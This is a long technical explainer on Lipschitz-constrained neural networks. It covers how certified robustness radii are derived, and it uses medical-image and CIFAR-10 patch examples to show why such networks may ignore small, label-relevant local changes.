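# Why Lipschitz-constrained neural networks can miss small, local changes in their input

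## Lipschitz bounds, margins and robustness certificates

A Lipschitz-constrained neural network's output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance its input moves. The smallest such multiple is the network's Lipschitz constant, L. Researchers build networks with a small, known L mainly to prove that slight tampering with an input cannot change the network's answer. The constraint also helps stabilise training and estimate distances between probability distributions. However, it limits the network's response to every change of a given size, including some small changes that carry the information the network is meant to detect.

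Consider two changes to a greyscale chest X-ray of 256 by 256 pixels, with brightness in steps from 0 to 255. The first randomly moves every pixel up or down by one step, which nobody looking at the image would see. The second paints over a nodule, a spot 8 pixels by 8 and 32 steps brighter than the tissue around it, with the grey of that tissue. The Euclidean length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. This is √65,536 × 1 = 256 for the noise and √64 × 32 = 256 for the painted-out nodule. The two changes have the same Euclidean length, even though a robust model should give the same diagnosis after the first and a different one after the second.

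Papers usually divide brightness by 255, which makes both lengths about 1.0. This is a realistic figure for work on guarantees. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) tested their method on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at radii including 1.0. They note that a change of this length is enough to alter one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

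### Adversarial examples and distances

The worry behind this work goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a wrong class of their choosing. They called the results adversarial examples, meaning inputs that look unchanged to a person but that the network misclassifies. They got AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, to label photographs of quite different things "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is under two steps out of 255. They called this a defect because imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter what a picture shows. That reasoning is surely right for the noise on the X-ray, but it fails for the nodule, which is perceptible even though it is just as small in Euclidean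 length.

So the choice of distance matters. Write δ for the list of changes to the input, one number per pixel. Three measures of its size recur in this literature:

- ℓ2, the Euclidean length already described;
- ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel;
- ℓ0, the number of pixels that change at all (strictly a count and not a norm).

The two changes to the X-ray are the same size in ℓ2 but differ in ℓ∞ and ℓ0. The noise is much smaller in ℓ∞, at 0.004 against 0.125 for the other change, but much larger in ℓ0, because it changes 65,536 pixels rather than 64. Most work on Lipschitz-constrained classifiers uses ℓ2, and distances below are in ℓ2 unless stated otherwise.

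### The Lipschitz constant, and why layers multiply

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant L depends on the norms used to measure changes in the input and output. For instance, the average brightness of an image with d pixels has constant 1/√d under the ℓ2 norm on the input and 1 under the ℓ∞ norm. For a smooth function with a single output, L is the greatest length of its gradient, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

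This is the global constant. A local Lipschitz constant applies the same definition only to inputs within a stated neighbourhood of one x, so it can be smaller but never larger. "Local" here means near x in the space of all possible images, not confined to one part of the picture, so a local constant has to cover faint noise over the whole image as well as a change to a few pixels. Local constants give better guarantees, which hold only within that neighbourhood, but they are hard to compute exactly for all but small networks.

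For a network, the usual route to L runs through its layers. Suppose f has constant L₁ and g, applied afterwards, has constant L₂. Then g can stretch the distance between f(x) and f(x′) by at most L₂, and f has already stretched the distance between x and x′ by at most L₁:

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖x − x′‖.

The constant of the combination is therefore at most L₂ · L₁, and the same argument extends to any number of layers. A linear layer computes Wx + b. Subtracting two outputs cancels the offset b and leaves W(x − x′). The most that W can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, called the spectral norm, so this is the layer's Lipschitz constant. ReLU, the common activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. So for a plain stack of linear layers and ReLUs, the product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on L.

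The product of the layers' spectral norms can be a very poor bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 3 and its second by 0.5, and the next multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 3. Each layer has spectral norm 3, so the product is 9, but together the layers multiply both coordinates by only 1.5. The product is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most is also the direction that the next stretches most. According to *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), the bound may lose a further factor at each activation layer.

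On ordinary trained networks, computed Lipschitz bounds are far larger than the sensitivity measured on sampled images. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports bounds of about 2,500 for AlexNet and 9.67 × 10¹² for the deeper GoogleNet. The largest ratios of output change to input change in the sampled images were 0.007 and 0.05, respectively. Sampling can only underestimate the true constant, so each network's constant lies between its sampled ratio and its computed bound, but the GoogleNet bound is too large to be of practical use.

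### From a margin to a certified radius

A classifier's label jumps when the input crosses a decision boundary, so a Lipschitz bound can hold for the scores behind the label but not for the label itself, unless the label never changes. Let F(x) be the list of scores, one per class, and let y be the class with the highest score. The margin M is the score of y minus the score of the runner-up. The guarantee comes from bounding how fast a change δ in the input can shrink M.

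Let a = F(x + δ) − F(x) be the resulting change in the scores. The Lipschitz bound gives ‖a‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖. For any rival class j, the gap between y and j changes by a_y − a_j. These two numbers share one budget, since a_y² + a_j² cannot exceed ‖a‖². The worst way to spend the budget is to lower the top score by ‖a‖/√2 and raise the rival's by the same amount, so that

|a_y − a_j| ≤ √2 · ‖a‖ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

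In other words, the difference between any two scores is √2·L-Lipschitz. Every such gap starts at M or more, so class y stays on top as long as √2 · L · ‖δ‖ < M. The certified radius is

R = M / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. They also give a sharper version for networks that end in a linear layer, which multiplies the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. For other distances, only the factor changes. Luo and colleagues derive a factor of 2^(1−1/p) for the ℓp distance, which is √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞, where both scores can change by the full amount at once.

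Suppose that a network with L = 1 gives the X-ray a score of 0.90 for "nodule" and 0.40 for "clear". The margin is 0.50, so the certified radius is 0.50/1.414, or about 0.35. Erasing an 8-by-8 spot that is c steps brighter than its surroundings is a change of length 8c/255, which is within the radius for any c up to 11. The certificate therefore covers erasing any spot this faint, wherever it lies. It does not cover erasing the 32-step nodule, which is a change of length 1.0, or adding the one-step noise of equal length. If the margin were 1.5, the radius would be 1.06 and the certificate would cover both changes. The classification would then provably remain "nodule" after the noise was added, and also after the nodule was erased.

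Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves R unchanged, because M and L both grow tenfold. A large margin therefore doesn't guarantee a large R unless L is small. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin of two classifiers around one small photograph. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, starts with a margin of 10.2 and loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of nearly 150. A 1-Lipschitz network, built so that L is at most 1, loses margin at a rate of at most 1.41, and its certified radius at the same photograph is about 0.24.

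Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much of a small image classifier's real robustness the formula recovers. With ordinary training, the layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant. Using local constants instead of the global one would have gained only another 13 per cent. They then trained for the certificate directly by adding √2·c·L to every score except the correct one, so that the correct score had to lead by enough to certify a chosen radius c. The factor of 40 fell to 1.42, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. Much of the looseness therefore seems to come from not training networks to have a tight bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues also point out that if c is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but does not respond to any change in its input.

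### What a certificate proves

As Brau and colleagues stress, a certified prediction can still be wrong. A network that misclassifies x by a large margin gives the same wrong label to every input within the certified radius. The proof also doesn't involve the correct label of the altered input, so the X-ray without its nodule can keep a valid certificate for the wrong answer.

Robustness and certifiability are also separate properties. A network may be hard to fool in practice even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, since the distance from an input to its decision boundary has a simple formula, but its margins may be so small that it is easy to fool.

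The usual score for these systems is certified robust accuracy (CRA), which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen ε. If a model classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, and 50 of those 80 have a certified radius of 0.5 or more, its CRA at 0.5 is 50 per cent. CRA is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because some predictions are stable even though the certificate can't prove it. It uses the original image's label for the whole ball of radius ε, so a model gets full credit for keeping its prediction constant there, including in any part of the ball where a radiologist would have changed the diagnosis.

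These certificates assume that L is a valid upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The power method, the standard quick way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Software flaws can cause worse errors. Brau and colleagues describe an audit by Tobler and others of the certifier for GloRo, a published method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42 per cent of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded inside that radius.

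### Randomised smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

Randomised smoothing reaches a similar guarantee without changing the network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs any classifier on each copy and returns the majority vote. If the top class wins with probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote cannot change within a radius of (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. This is also a Lipschitz certificate. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, show for σ = 1 that the transformed vote share Φ⁻¹(p) is 1-Lipschitz in the input, and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*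 (2019) states the general constant, 1/σ. The gap between two transformed shares can therefore shrink at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing the gap by that rate gives Cohen and colleagues' radius. The bound holds however erratic the underlying classifier is. However, one can only estimate p_A and p_B by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability and requires many runs of the network per input.

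### From large layer norms to Lipschitz by design

Szegedy and colleagues published the first bound of this kind on a neural network in the paper that named adversarial examples. Their upper bounds for AlexNet's eight main layers ranged from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to roughly 790,000. At that L, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.00001, far less than one brightness step in one pixel. They noted that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, although large bounds do not show that any exist, and therefore suggested penalising the bounds during training.

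Cisse and others applied the idea in 2017 in Parseval networks, whose training penalty pushes each weight matrix towards being orthogonal, since an orthogonal matrix preserves length. The penalty only brings the Lipschitz constant close to its target, whereas later designs built the constraint into the layers. But a layer that can never stretch a signal will often shrink it, and the shrinkage compounds over many layers, leaving the network much less sensitive than its bound allows. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem in image networks by using convolutions that are orthogonal by construction, extending earlier work by Anil and others on fully connected networks. Most such networks had 32 million parameters or fewer before *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced 1-Lipschitz networks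 with one to two billion.

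## How far a small region can move the output

Take a network with Lipschitz constant L, change k of its input values by a each, and leave the rest alone. The squares of the changes add up to k·a², so the whole change has Euclidean length a√k, and the definition of L gives

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · a · √k.

If the values change by unequal amounts, the same formula holds with a as their root-mean-square change. The positions of the k values don't matter, so a compact patch and k scattered specks have the same limit. The limit is proportional to the contrast a and to the square root of k. Doubling the width of a square patch therefore quadruples its area but only doubles the limit.

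Suppose the input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with values from 0 to 1, as in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and repainting a 3-by-3 patch in all three colour channels changes 27 of them. If each of the 27 moves by 0.5, the change has length 0.5 × √27 = 2.60. Brightening the whole image by 0.05 has length 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.77. The bound therefore allows the output to change slightly more when the whole image brightens by 0.05 than when a patch turns from mid-grey to white.

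Because the limit on the output change grows with the square root of the number of values changed, it shrinks more slowly than the region does. The patch holds less than 1 per cent of the image's values, but its limit is over 9 per cent of the limit for changing the whole image by the same 0.5. The problem arises when the small region's effect on the output has to compete with that of a weak change spread over the whole image.

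At a contrast of 0.1, the same patch has length 0.52. Whether a certificate covers it depends on the radius, and the usual radii differ a good deal between methods. Hu and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, whereas Cohen and colleagues go up to 1.5 on the same images. The faint patch lies inside a radius of 1 but outside 108/255. Dividing each radius by √k gives the largest change per value that fits inside it, here in brightness steps out of 255:

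| Certified radius | Whole image | 3×3 patch | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.6 | 6.9 | 20.8 |
| 72/255 | 1.3 | 13.9 | 41.6 |
| 108/255 | 1.9 | 20.8 | 62.4 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 49.1 | 147.2 |

A certified radius of 108/255 still allows the network's prediction to change when a 3-by-3 patch brightens by 21 steps. A radius of 1 guarantees that the prediction stays the same when any such patch brightens by up to 49 steps.

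### Two inputs with different correct labels

None of this is a problem if the patch is irrelevant to the task. Suppose instead that the patch decides the label, so that x and x′ lie a distance d apart and have different correct labels, y and y′. Suppose also that the network classifies both correctly, with margins M and M′. Let g be the score of y minus the score of y′. At x, the score of y leads every other score by at least M, so g(x) ≥ M. At x′ the lead goes the other way, so −g(x′) ≥ M′. The difference between any two scores is √2·L-Lipschitz, and adding the two inequalities gives

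M + M′ ≤ g(x) − g(x′) ≤ √2 · L · d.

Dividing by √2·L turns margins into certified radii:

R + R′ ≤ d.

The same limit on the radii applies to any valid certification method, including randomised smoothing. If R + R′ were greater than d, the two certified balls would overlap, and any point in the overlap would need both labels. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses the equal-radius case as a step in a proof: if a classifier is robust at radius δ around every data point, points of different classes lie at least 2δ apart.

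For the faint patch, d is 0.52. Both images can have a certified radius of 36/255, since two such radii add up to 0.28, but they can't both have one of 72/255, since the sum would be 0.56. At most one of the two images can therefore pass a test at 72/255, however good the network is.

A certified radius R larger than d at x is worse. If the network classifies x correctly as y, it must misclassify x′, because x′ lies inside the certified ball and also gets the label y. This happened to the X-ray with a certified radius of 1.06, since the image without the nodule was only 1.00 away.

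*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) states the general version. It defines the length of the smallest change to x after which a person would give it a different valid label, which this report calls the label-changing distance. A model that is robust beyond this distance must misclassify the nearest relabelled input, while one that is robust only up to it may still change its prediction under longer changes that don't affect the correct label. If some harmless change is longer than some label-changing one, no radius avoids both failures. This is true of the 32-by-32 image whenever its label depends on the patch, since a radius large enough to cover the overall brightening (2.77) also covers repainting the patch (2.60).

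Tramèr and colleagues give an example from ImageNet in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of length 19. They also show random noise of the same length, which they describe as imperceptible. At the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels, noise of length 19 moves each value by about 0.05. A replacement object that differs from the original by 0.3 per value reaches the same length with an area of about 37 by 37 pixels, under 3 per cent of the image. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the conflict must arise in any dataset that contains small objects, because covering a small object takes only a change of small length.

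### Whether a classifier can reach the limit

Lipschitz networks need not fall far short of the limit R + R′ ≤ d. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, construct a classifier that reaches it whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. Its score for each class is the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and the lowest score wins. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by less than r changes each score by less than 1. At a member of class y, the score for y is 0 and every other score is at least 2, so after such a move the score for y is below 1 and the others are above 1. The classifier therefore predicts y throughout a ball of radius r around that member.

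*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves a more general result. For any classifier, let d(x) be the distance from x to the decision boundary, and give the predicted class the score d(x) and every other class 0. The difference between any two of these scores is 1-Lipschitz, so the certified radius at x is exactly d(x). In principle, then, a global Lipschitz bound imposes no restriction beyond those that robustness itself imposes. Any classifier that is robust and sensitive in the right places has a Lipschitz score function that certifies it.

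Ordinary datasets mostly do not contain pairs that are too close. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes. It was 0.212 on CIFAR-10, where attacks typically use a radius of 0.031. On a subset of ImageNet, excluding a few duplicate or very noisy images, it was 0.180, and attacks there typically use 0.005. For ℓ2, *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) took one pair of classes from each dataset and computed the loss forced on any classifier by pairwise overlaps between balls of a given radius around images from opposite classes. This loss became noticeable only at radii of about 3.0 for MNIST and 4.0 for CIFAR-10. Two equal balls meet when their centres are two radii apart, so the closest images from the two chosen classes must be roughly 6 apart in MNIST and 8 apart in CIFAR-10.

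Across all ten classes of CIFAR-10, some images come closer than that. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) reports millions of conflicts among three or four images at a radius of 3, so some images of different classes are less than about 6 apart. At radii of 1.0 and 2.0, it still finds zero unavoidable error, yet the best certifiably robust models it compares had error rates of 60 and 80 per cent. Conflicts between images in the dataset can't explain that gap. Part of the explanation may be that a good classifier can exist and still be hard to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves that the nearest-neighbour rule gets 99 per cent robust accuracy at half the achievable ℓ∞ radius δ if it has about 37·(1/δ)^d training examples, where d is now the number of input values. For δ = 8/255 and 3,072 values, that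 is more than 10^4,600 images. Fewer might be enough, but the result gives no reason to expect the ideal classifier from a realistic training set.

These measurements compare only images in the dataset, and the distance to a label-changing edit can be far smaller. If a photograph's label depends on a faint 3-by-3 patch, the nearest version with a different label may be 0.52 away, while the nearest photograph of another class in the dataset is several units away. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that close pairs might exist in the underlying distribution but be too rare to appear in a test set. Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues note that MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so even an infinitely large version of the dataset might not contain the altered digits that robust models later misclassified in their tests. The separation between classes in a benchmark therefore shows that high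 certified accuracy on it is possible, but the certified radius may still include small edits that change an image's correct label.

### The same patch under other distances

Everything so far has used ℓ2. For a general ℓp norm, the length of the change is a·k^(1/p), which is a√k for ℓ2 and simply a for ℓ∞, however many values change. The ℓ0 count ignores a and depends only on the number of pixels. The ranking of the three example changes depends heavily on this choice:

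| Change to a 32×32 colour image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch, contrast 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.60 | 9 |
| 3×3 patch, contrast 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 9 |
| Whole image, shift of 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.77 | 1,024 |

In ℓ∞, the strong patch is ten times as large as the overall shift. A network with constant 1 for ℓ∞ can therefore change its output by up to 0.5 in response to the patch, but only 0.05 in response to the shift. Even the faint patch exceeds 8/255, a common radius for attacks on CIFAR-10. In ℓ0, the patch is smaller than the shift because it changes only nine pixels. A guarantee against changes to any nine pixels covers every change to the patch, at any contrast, so it is the worst choice for a task in which nine pixels can determine the answer.

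The limit on pairs holds for all these distances, since the argument about overlapping balls uses only the triangle inequality. Networks can reach this limit in ℓ∞ too. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves this for networks whose units compute the ℓ∞ distance between their input and a stored point. Two layers are enough for perfect certified robustness on any training set whose classes are far enough apart. The paper contrasts this with interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through each layer of a conventional network and fails on one separated dataset with only three points.

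An ℓ2 certificate also gives an ℓ∞ certificate, though a weak one. Changing all d input values by a moves the input an ℓ2 distance of a√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 1 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.018, or 4.6 brightness steps. It is hard to do much better with randomised smoothing. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the noise is independent and identically distributed across values, the largest ℓp radius that the vote shares can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2−1/p) for any p above 2. For ℓ∞ this is again 1/√d.

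ℓ∞ is not simply the right distance for local changes. It allows for strong contrast in a small area, but an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 covers every object that differs from its background by 8 steps or less, even one that fills half the picture. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which a change of 16/255 is enough to make a photograph of a cat look like a shower-curtain print. They also prove that a distance free of such conflicts is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because a nearest-neighbour rule that used it would make no mistakes. Another distance can still help with a particular task, but no distance is likely to remove the conflict everywhere.

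### Resolution

The ℓ2 length of an object also depends on the image resolution, which the camera or the preprocessing sets. If an image is enlarged by a factor of r in each direction, an object of the same contrast covers r² times as many pixels, so its length grows by a factor of √(r²) = r. Going from 300 to 1,024 pixels a side multiplies the length by about 3.4.

In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) used these two sizes to test an object detector they built from Lipschitz-constrained layers. They resized the everyday photographs of the Pascal VOC dataset to 300 by 300 pixels and attacked the detector with changes of length up to 3. For road scenes and for runways seen from the air, they used 1,024 by 1,024 pixels "to cope with small objects" and a main attack budget of 1. Consider an object that spans a thirtieth of the image in each direction and differs from its background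 by 0.1 in each of the three colour channels. At the smaller size, the object is 10 pixels wide, and erasing it takes a change of length 0.1 × √300 = 1.7, well within the budget of 3. At the larger size, it is 34 pixels wide and the length is 5.9, nearly six times the budget of 1. Relative to the object, the second attack is about ten times weaker than the first. Radii at different resolutions are therefore comparable only after rescaling.

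The rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the object and the noise. Independent noise of standard deviation s has a typical length of s√d, and d also grows with r², so noise of a fixed strength per pixel becomes 3.4 times as long too. A higher resolution moves the object outside a fixed radius, but covering the same noise per pixel then requires a radius 3.4 times as large, which includes the object again.

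Cohen and colleagues argue by construction that larger images can have larger certified radii. A smoothed classifier that works on small images can be extended to images twice as wide and high by averaging each 2-by-2 block of pixels and passing the result to the original classifier. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the new classifier tolerates twice the noise and has twice the certified radius. The same construction works for a Lipschitz network. Averaging four values has Lipschitz constant 1/2, so adding this step before the network halves its constant L without changing the margins, which doubles the certified radius R. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) followed this scaling when it resized CIFAR-10 images to 32, 48 and 64 pixels a side, with ℓ2 training radii of 0.435, 0.6525 and 0.87.

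Kumar and colleagues object that this situation is artificial. People usually collect high-resolution images because the task needs detail that a small image would lose, and the block-averaging classifier discards that detail. On rescaled copies of CIFAR-10, they did find that certified radii grew with resolution. But between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose images are seven times as wide, the certified radius at a fixed noise level hardly grew. ImageNet is also a harder task with many more classes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine detail. The geometry still supports their objection, because a nine-pixel detail has the same ℓ2 length in a large image as in a small one, while the noise across the large image has a greater ℓ2 length.

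### A ceiling on the response

The inequality limits how much the network can respond to a change in a patch, but the actual response can be anywhere from zero to that limit. Three scores, all allowed by L = 1, show this range. The first is the sum of the patch's 27 values divided by √27. Shifting all of those values by 0.5 changes this score by 2.60, the most the bound permits, while brightening the whole image by 0.05 changes it by only 0.26. The second is the sum of all 3,072 values in the image divided by √3,072. It changes by 0.24 for the patch and 2.77 for the brightening. The third is constant, so neither change affects it.

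The first score covers only one fixed position, but computing the same score at every position and taking the largest gives a detector that covers them all. This detector is still 1-Lipschitz, because the maximum of several 1-Lipschitz functions is 1-Lipschitz. On a plain black background, a patch changes its output by the full 2.60 wherever the patch appears.

Certificates are also too cautious when the output changes less than the Lipschitz bound allows. Brau and colleagues explain this for two classes, with a single score that is zero on the decision boundary. If the score is 1-Lipschitz, its absolute value can't exceed the distance to the boundary. Wherever its gradient norm is below 1, that value grows more slowly than the distance, so the certificate understates how far away the boundary is. A network can therefore have a small certified radius and still be insensitive to the patch.

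*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference through the singular values of a linear classifier's weight matrix. A Lipschitz bound constrains only the largest singular value. The smallest singular value and the directions that the matrix sends to zero determine which changes the classifier barely responds to or misses entirely. In a general matrix, the smallest singular value is independent of the largest.

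## How spectral normalisation weakens local signals layer by layer

The most common way to keep a layer from stretching its input is spectral normalisation, which divides the layer's weights by an estimate of their largest singular value. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for the discriminator, the part of an image-generating system that learns to tell real images from generated ones. The division brings the largest singular value to 1 and scales all the others by the same factor, so they stay below 1. A local change that lies along one of these weaker directions shrinks at every layer.

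### Estimating the norm and dividing by it

Power iteration estimates the largest singular value of a weight matrix W without computing the others, which would be slow for a large matrix at each training step. It starts from a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. The length of Wv is then close to that value.

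Suppose W multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 1, and v starts with equal parts of both. The first estimate of W's norm is √5, or 2.24. After one round, the ratio of the two parts is 9 to 1 and the estimate is 2.98. After two rounds, the estimate is 2.9998. Dividing W by the first estimate would leave a layer of norm 1.34, and ten such layers could stretch a signal by a factor of about 19. During training, one round per update is usually enough, because the weights change little between updates and each round can start from the previous vector.

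Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by their largest singular value, so singular values of 3, 1.5 and 0.3 become 1, 0.5 and 0.1. A signal with a gain of 1 in every layer keeps its full size, but after ten layers with a gain of 0.5, only about 0.001 of it (0.5¹⁰) is left, even though the product of the layer norms is still 1.

Miyato and colleagues count this freedom as an advantage. Weight normalisation, an earlier method, fixes the length of each row of W and therefore the sum of the squared singular values. A layer can then pass one direction as strongly as possible only by setting all the other singular values to zero. Spectral normalisation avoids this conflict because it constrains only the largest singular value. Miyato and colleagues also criticise a penalty that pushes every singular value to 1, because they say it destroys the information in the spectrum. They show that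 their method adds a term to the gradient that discourages a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction. But the method does not set the minimum strength for weak directions that a faint feature needs to survive many layers.

The shrinkage also affects learning, because training sends the gradient of the loss backwards through the transposed weight matrices, which have the same singular values. If a feature shrinks to 0.001 of its size on the way to the output, the gradient returning along the same path shrinks by the same factor, so the early layers get little information about how to use the feature. Li and colleagues call this gradient norm attenuation and report that convolutional networks with a tight constraint of this kind tend to lose expressive power during training as singular values vanish.

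### Two norms for one convolution

A convolution applies the same small kernel at every position of an image. Miyato and colleagues flatten the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and use that matrix's spectral norm, noting in a footnote that the result may be off by a fixed factor. The matrix describes how the kernel acts on a single patch of the image. The convolution applies the kernel to overlapping patches, and with a k-by-k kernel each input value belongs to k² of them. The convolution's true norm can therefore be up to k times the norm of the matrix.

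Applying the kernel [1, 2, 1]/4 along the rows and then the columns of an image blurs it. The combined kernel has nine entries, and their Euclidean length, the flattened norm, is 0.375. The true norm of the blur is 1, because it leaves a uniform image unchanged and can't stretch any input. Dividing the kernel by 0.375 would produce a layer that stretches uniform changes by a factor of 2.67, so the network would not be 1-Lipschitz.

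Dividing by k times the flattened norm is always safe but can shrink signals far more than necessary. For a 3-by-3 kernel that copies its input, both norms are 1, so no division is needed, yet the rule divides by 3. Ten such layers shrink every signal to 1/59,049 of its original size. Li and colleagues object more generally that a conservative bound biases the network towards convolutions with low Lipschitz constants.

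*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) avoids both errors by running power iteration through the convolution itself and its transpose, starting from a random array with the same shape as the layer's input. This gives the true norm, but the amount of computation now grows with the size of the image. The examples below assume the true norm.

### A single pixel after ten blurs

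Because its true norm is 1, the blur already satisfies the constraint and spectral normalisation leaves it alone. Stack ten of these blurs with no activations between them, on a 32-by-32 image whose edges wrap around. The share of Euclidean length that survives depends on the shape of the change:

| Change | After one layer | After ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightening | 1 | 1 |
| 3×3 patch | 0.75 | 0.35 |
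| Single pixel | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Checkerboard | 0 | 0 |

The differences come from spatial frequency. Any pattern is a sum of waves, and along each image axis the blur multiplies a wave of frequency ω by (1 + cos ω)/2. This factor is 1 for a uniform pattern, where ω = 0, a half for a wave that repeats every four pixels, and 0 for one that alternates from pixel to pixel. Ten layers raise the factor to the tenth power. A single-pixel change contains every frequency in equal amounts, so it loses most of its length, but the lowest frequencies always remain. After n layers its length is roughly 0.4/√n, which falls much more slowly than the length of a change in a direction with a gain of 0.5 per layer.

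Repeated blurring weakens a small patch relative to an overall shift in brightness, although the Lipschitz bound does not require this. In the earlier comparison, the high-contrast 3-by-3 patch had a length of 2.60 and the overall brightening had a length of 2.77. After ten blurs of each channel, the patch's length falls to 0.92, while the brightening's is unchanged.

A learned kernel doesn't have to be a blur. The kernel [−1, 2, −1]/4, applied in both directions, also has norm 1, but it leaves the checkerboard unchanged and removes uniform brightening at the first layer. A single-pixel change again keeps 0.125 of its length after ten layers. Spectral normalisation therefore allows a network to preserve either broad or local changes better, depending on the kernels it learns. However, a single-pixel change keeps its full length only if the gain is 1 at every frequency, so any single-channel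 filter that favours some frequencies over others must weaken it.

### Pooling over positions

Most classifiers end by pooling, which combines the values at all positions of each channel into one number. For a channel with 1,024 positions, the average has a Lipschitz constant of 1/32, so it can be multiplied by 32 and the layer will still be 1-Lipschitz. This rescaled average equals the sum of the values divided by 32. A change at one position therefore moves the output by only 1/32 of the change, or about 3 per cent, while a uniform change across all positions keeps its full norm.

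Blurring before average pooling adds no further loss, because a blur spreads a change out without altering its sum, and average pooling depends only on the sum. Ten blurs followed by average pooling therefore respond to a change in a single pixel exactly as average pooling does alone.

The ℓ2 pool in LipNeXt, the large 1-Lipschitz image network by Hu and colleagues, takes the square root of the sum of squares over all positions in a channel, so its response to a new activation depends on the others in that channel. Suppose the existing activations have an ℓ2 norm of 10 and an activation of 1 appears at a position that was previously zero. The output rises from 10 to √101, a change of about 0.05. Halving the new activation would reduce that change to about a quarter. If the rest of the channel were zero, the original activation of 1 would raise the output by 1.

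The gain of ℓ2 pooling for a small change at one position is the activation already there divided by the ℓ2 norm of the whole channel. The pooled output therefore responds strongly when a dominant feature grows, but weakly when a new feature appears in a channel that is already active elsewhere. Max pooling depends only on the largest activation, so a new activation raises the output by the amount it exceeds the previous maximum.

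### Why ReLU loses half of an absolute value

Activations can also weaken a local signal. Suppose a unit should respond equally to a spot that is brighter than its surroundings and to one that is darker. It has to compute |x| from a signed contrast x. With ReLU, the usual recipe is

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

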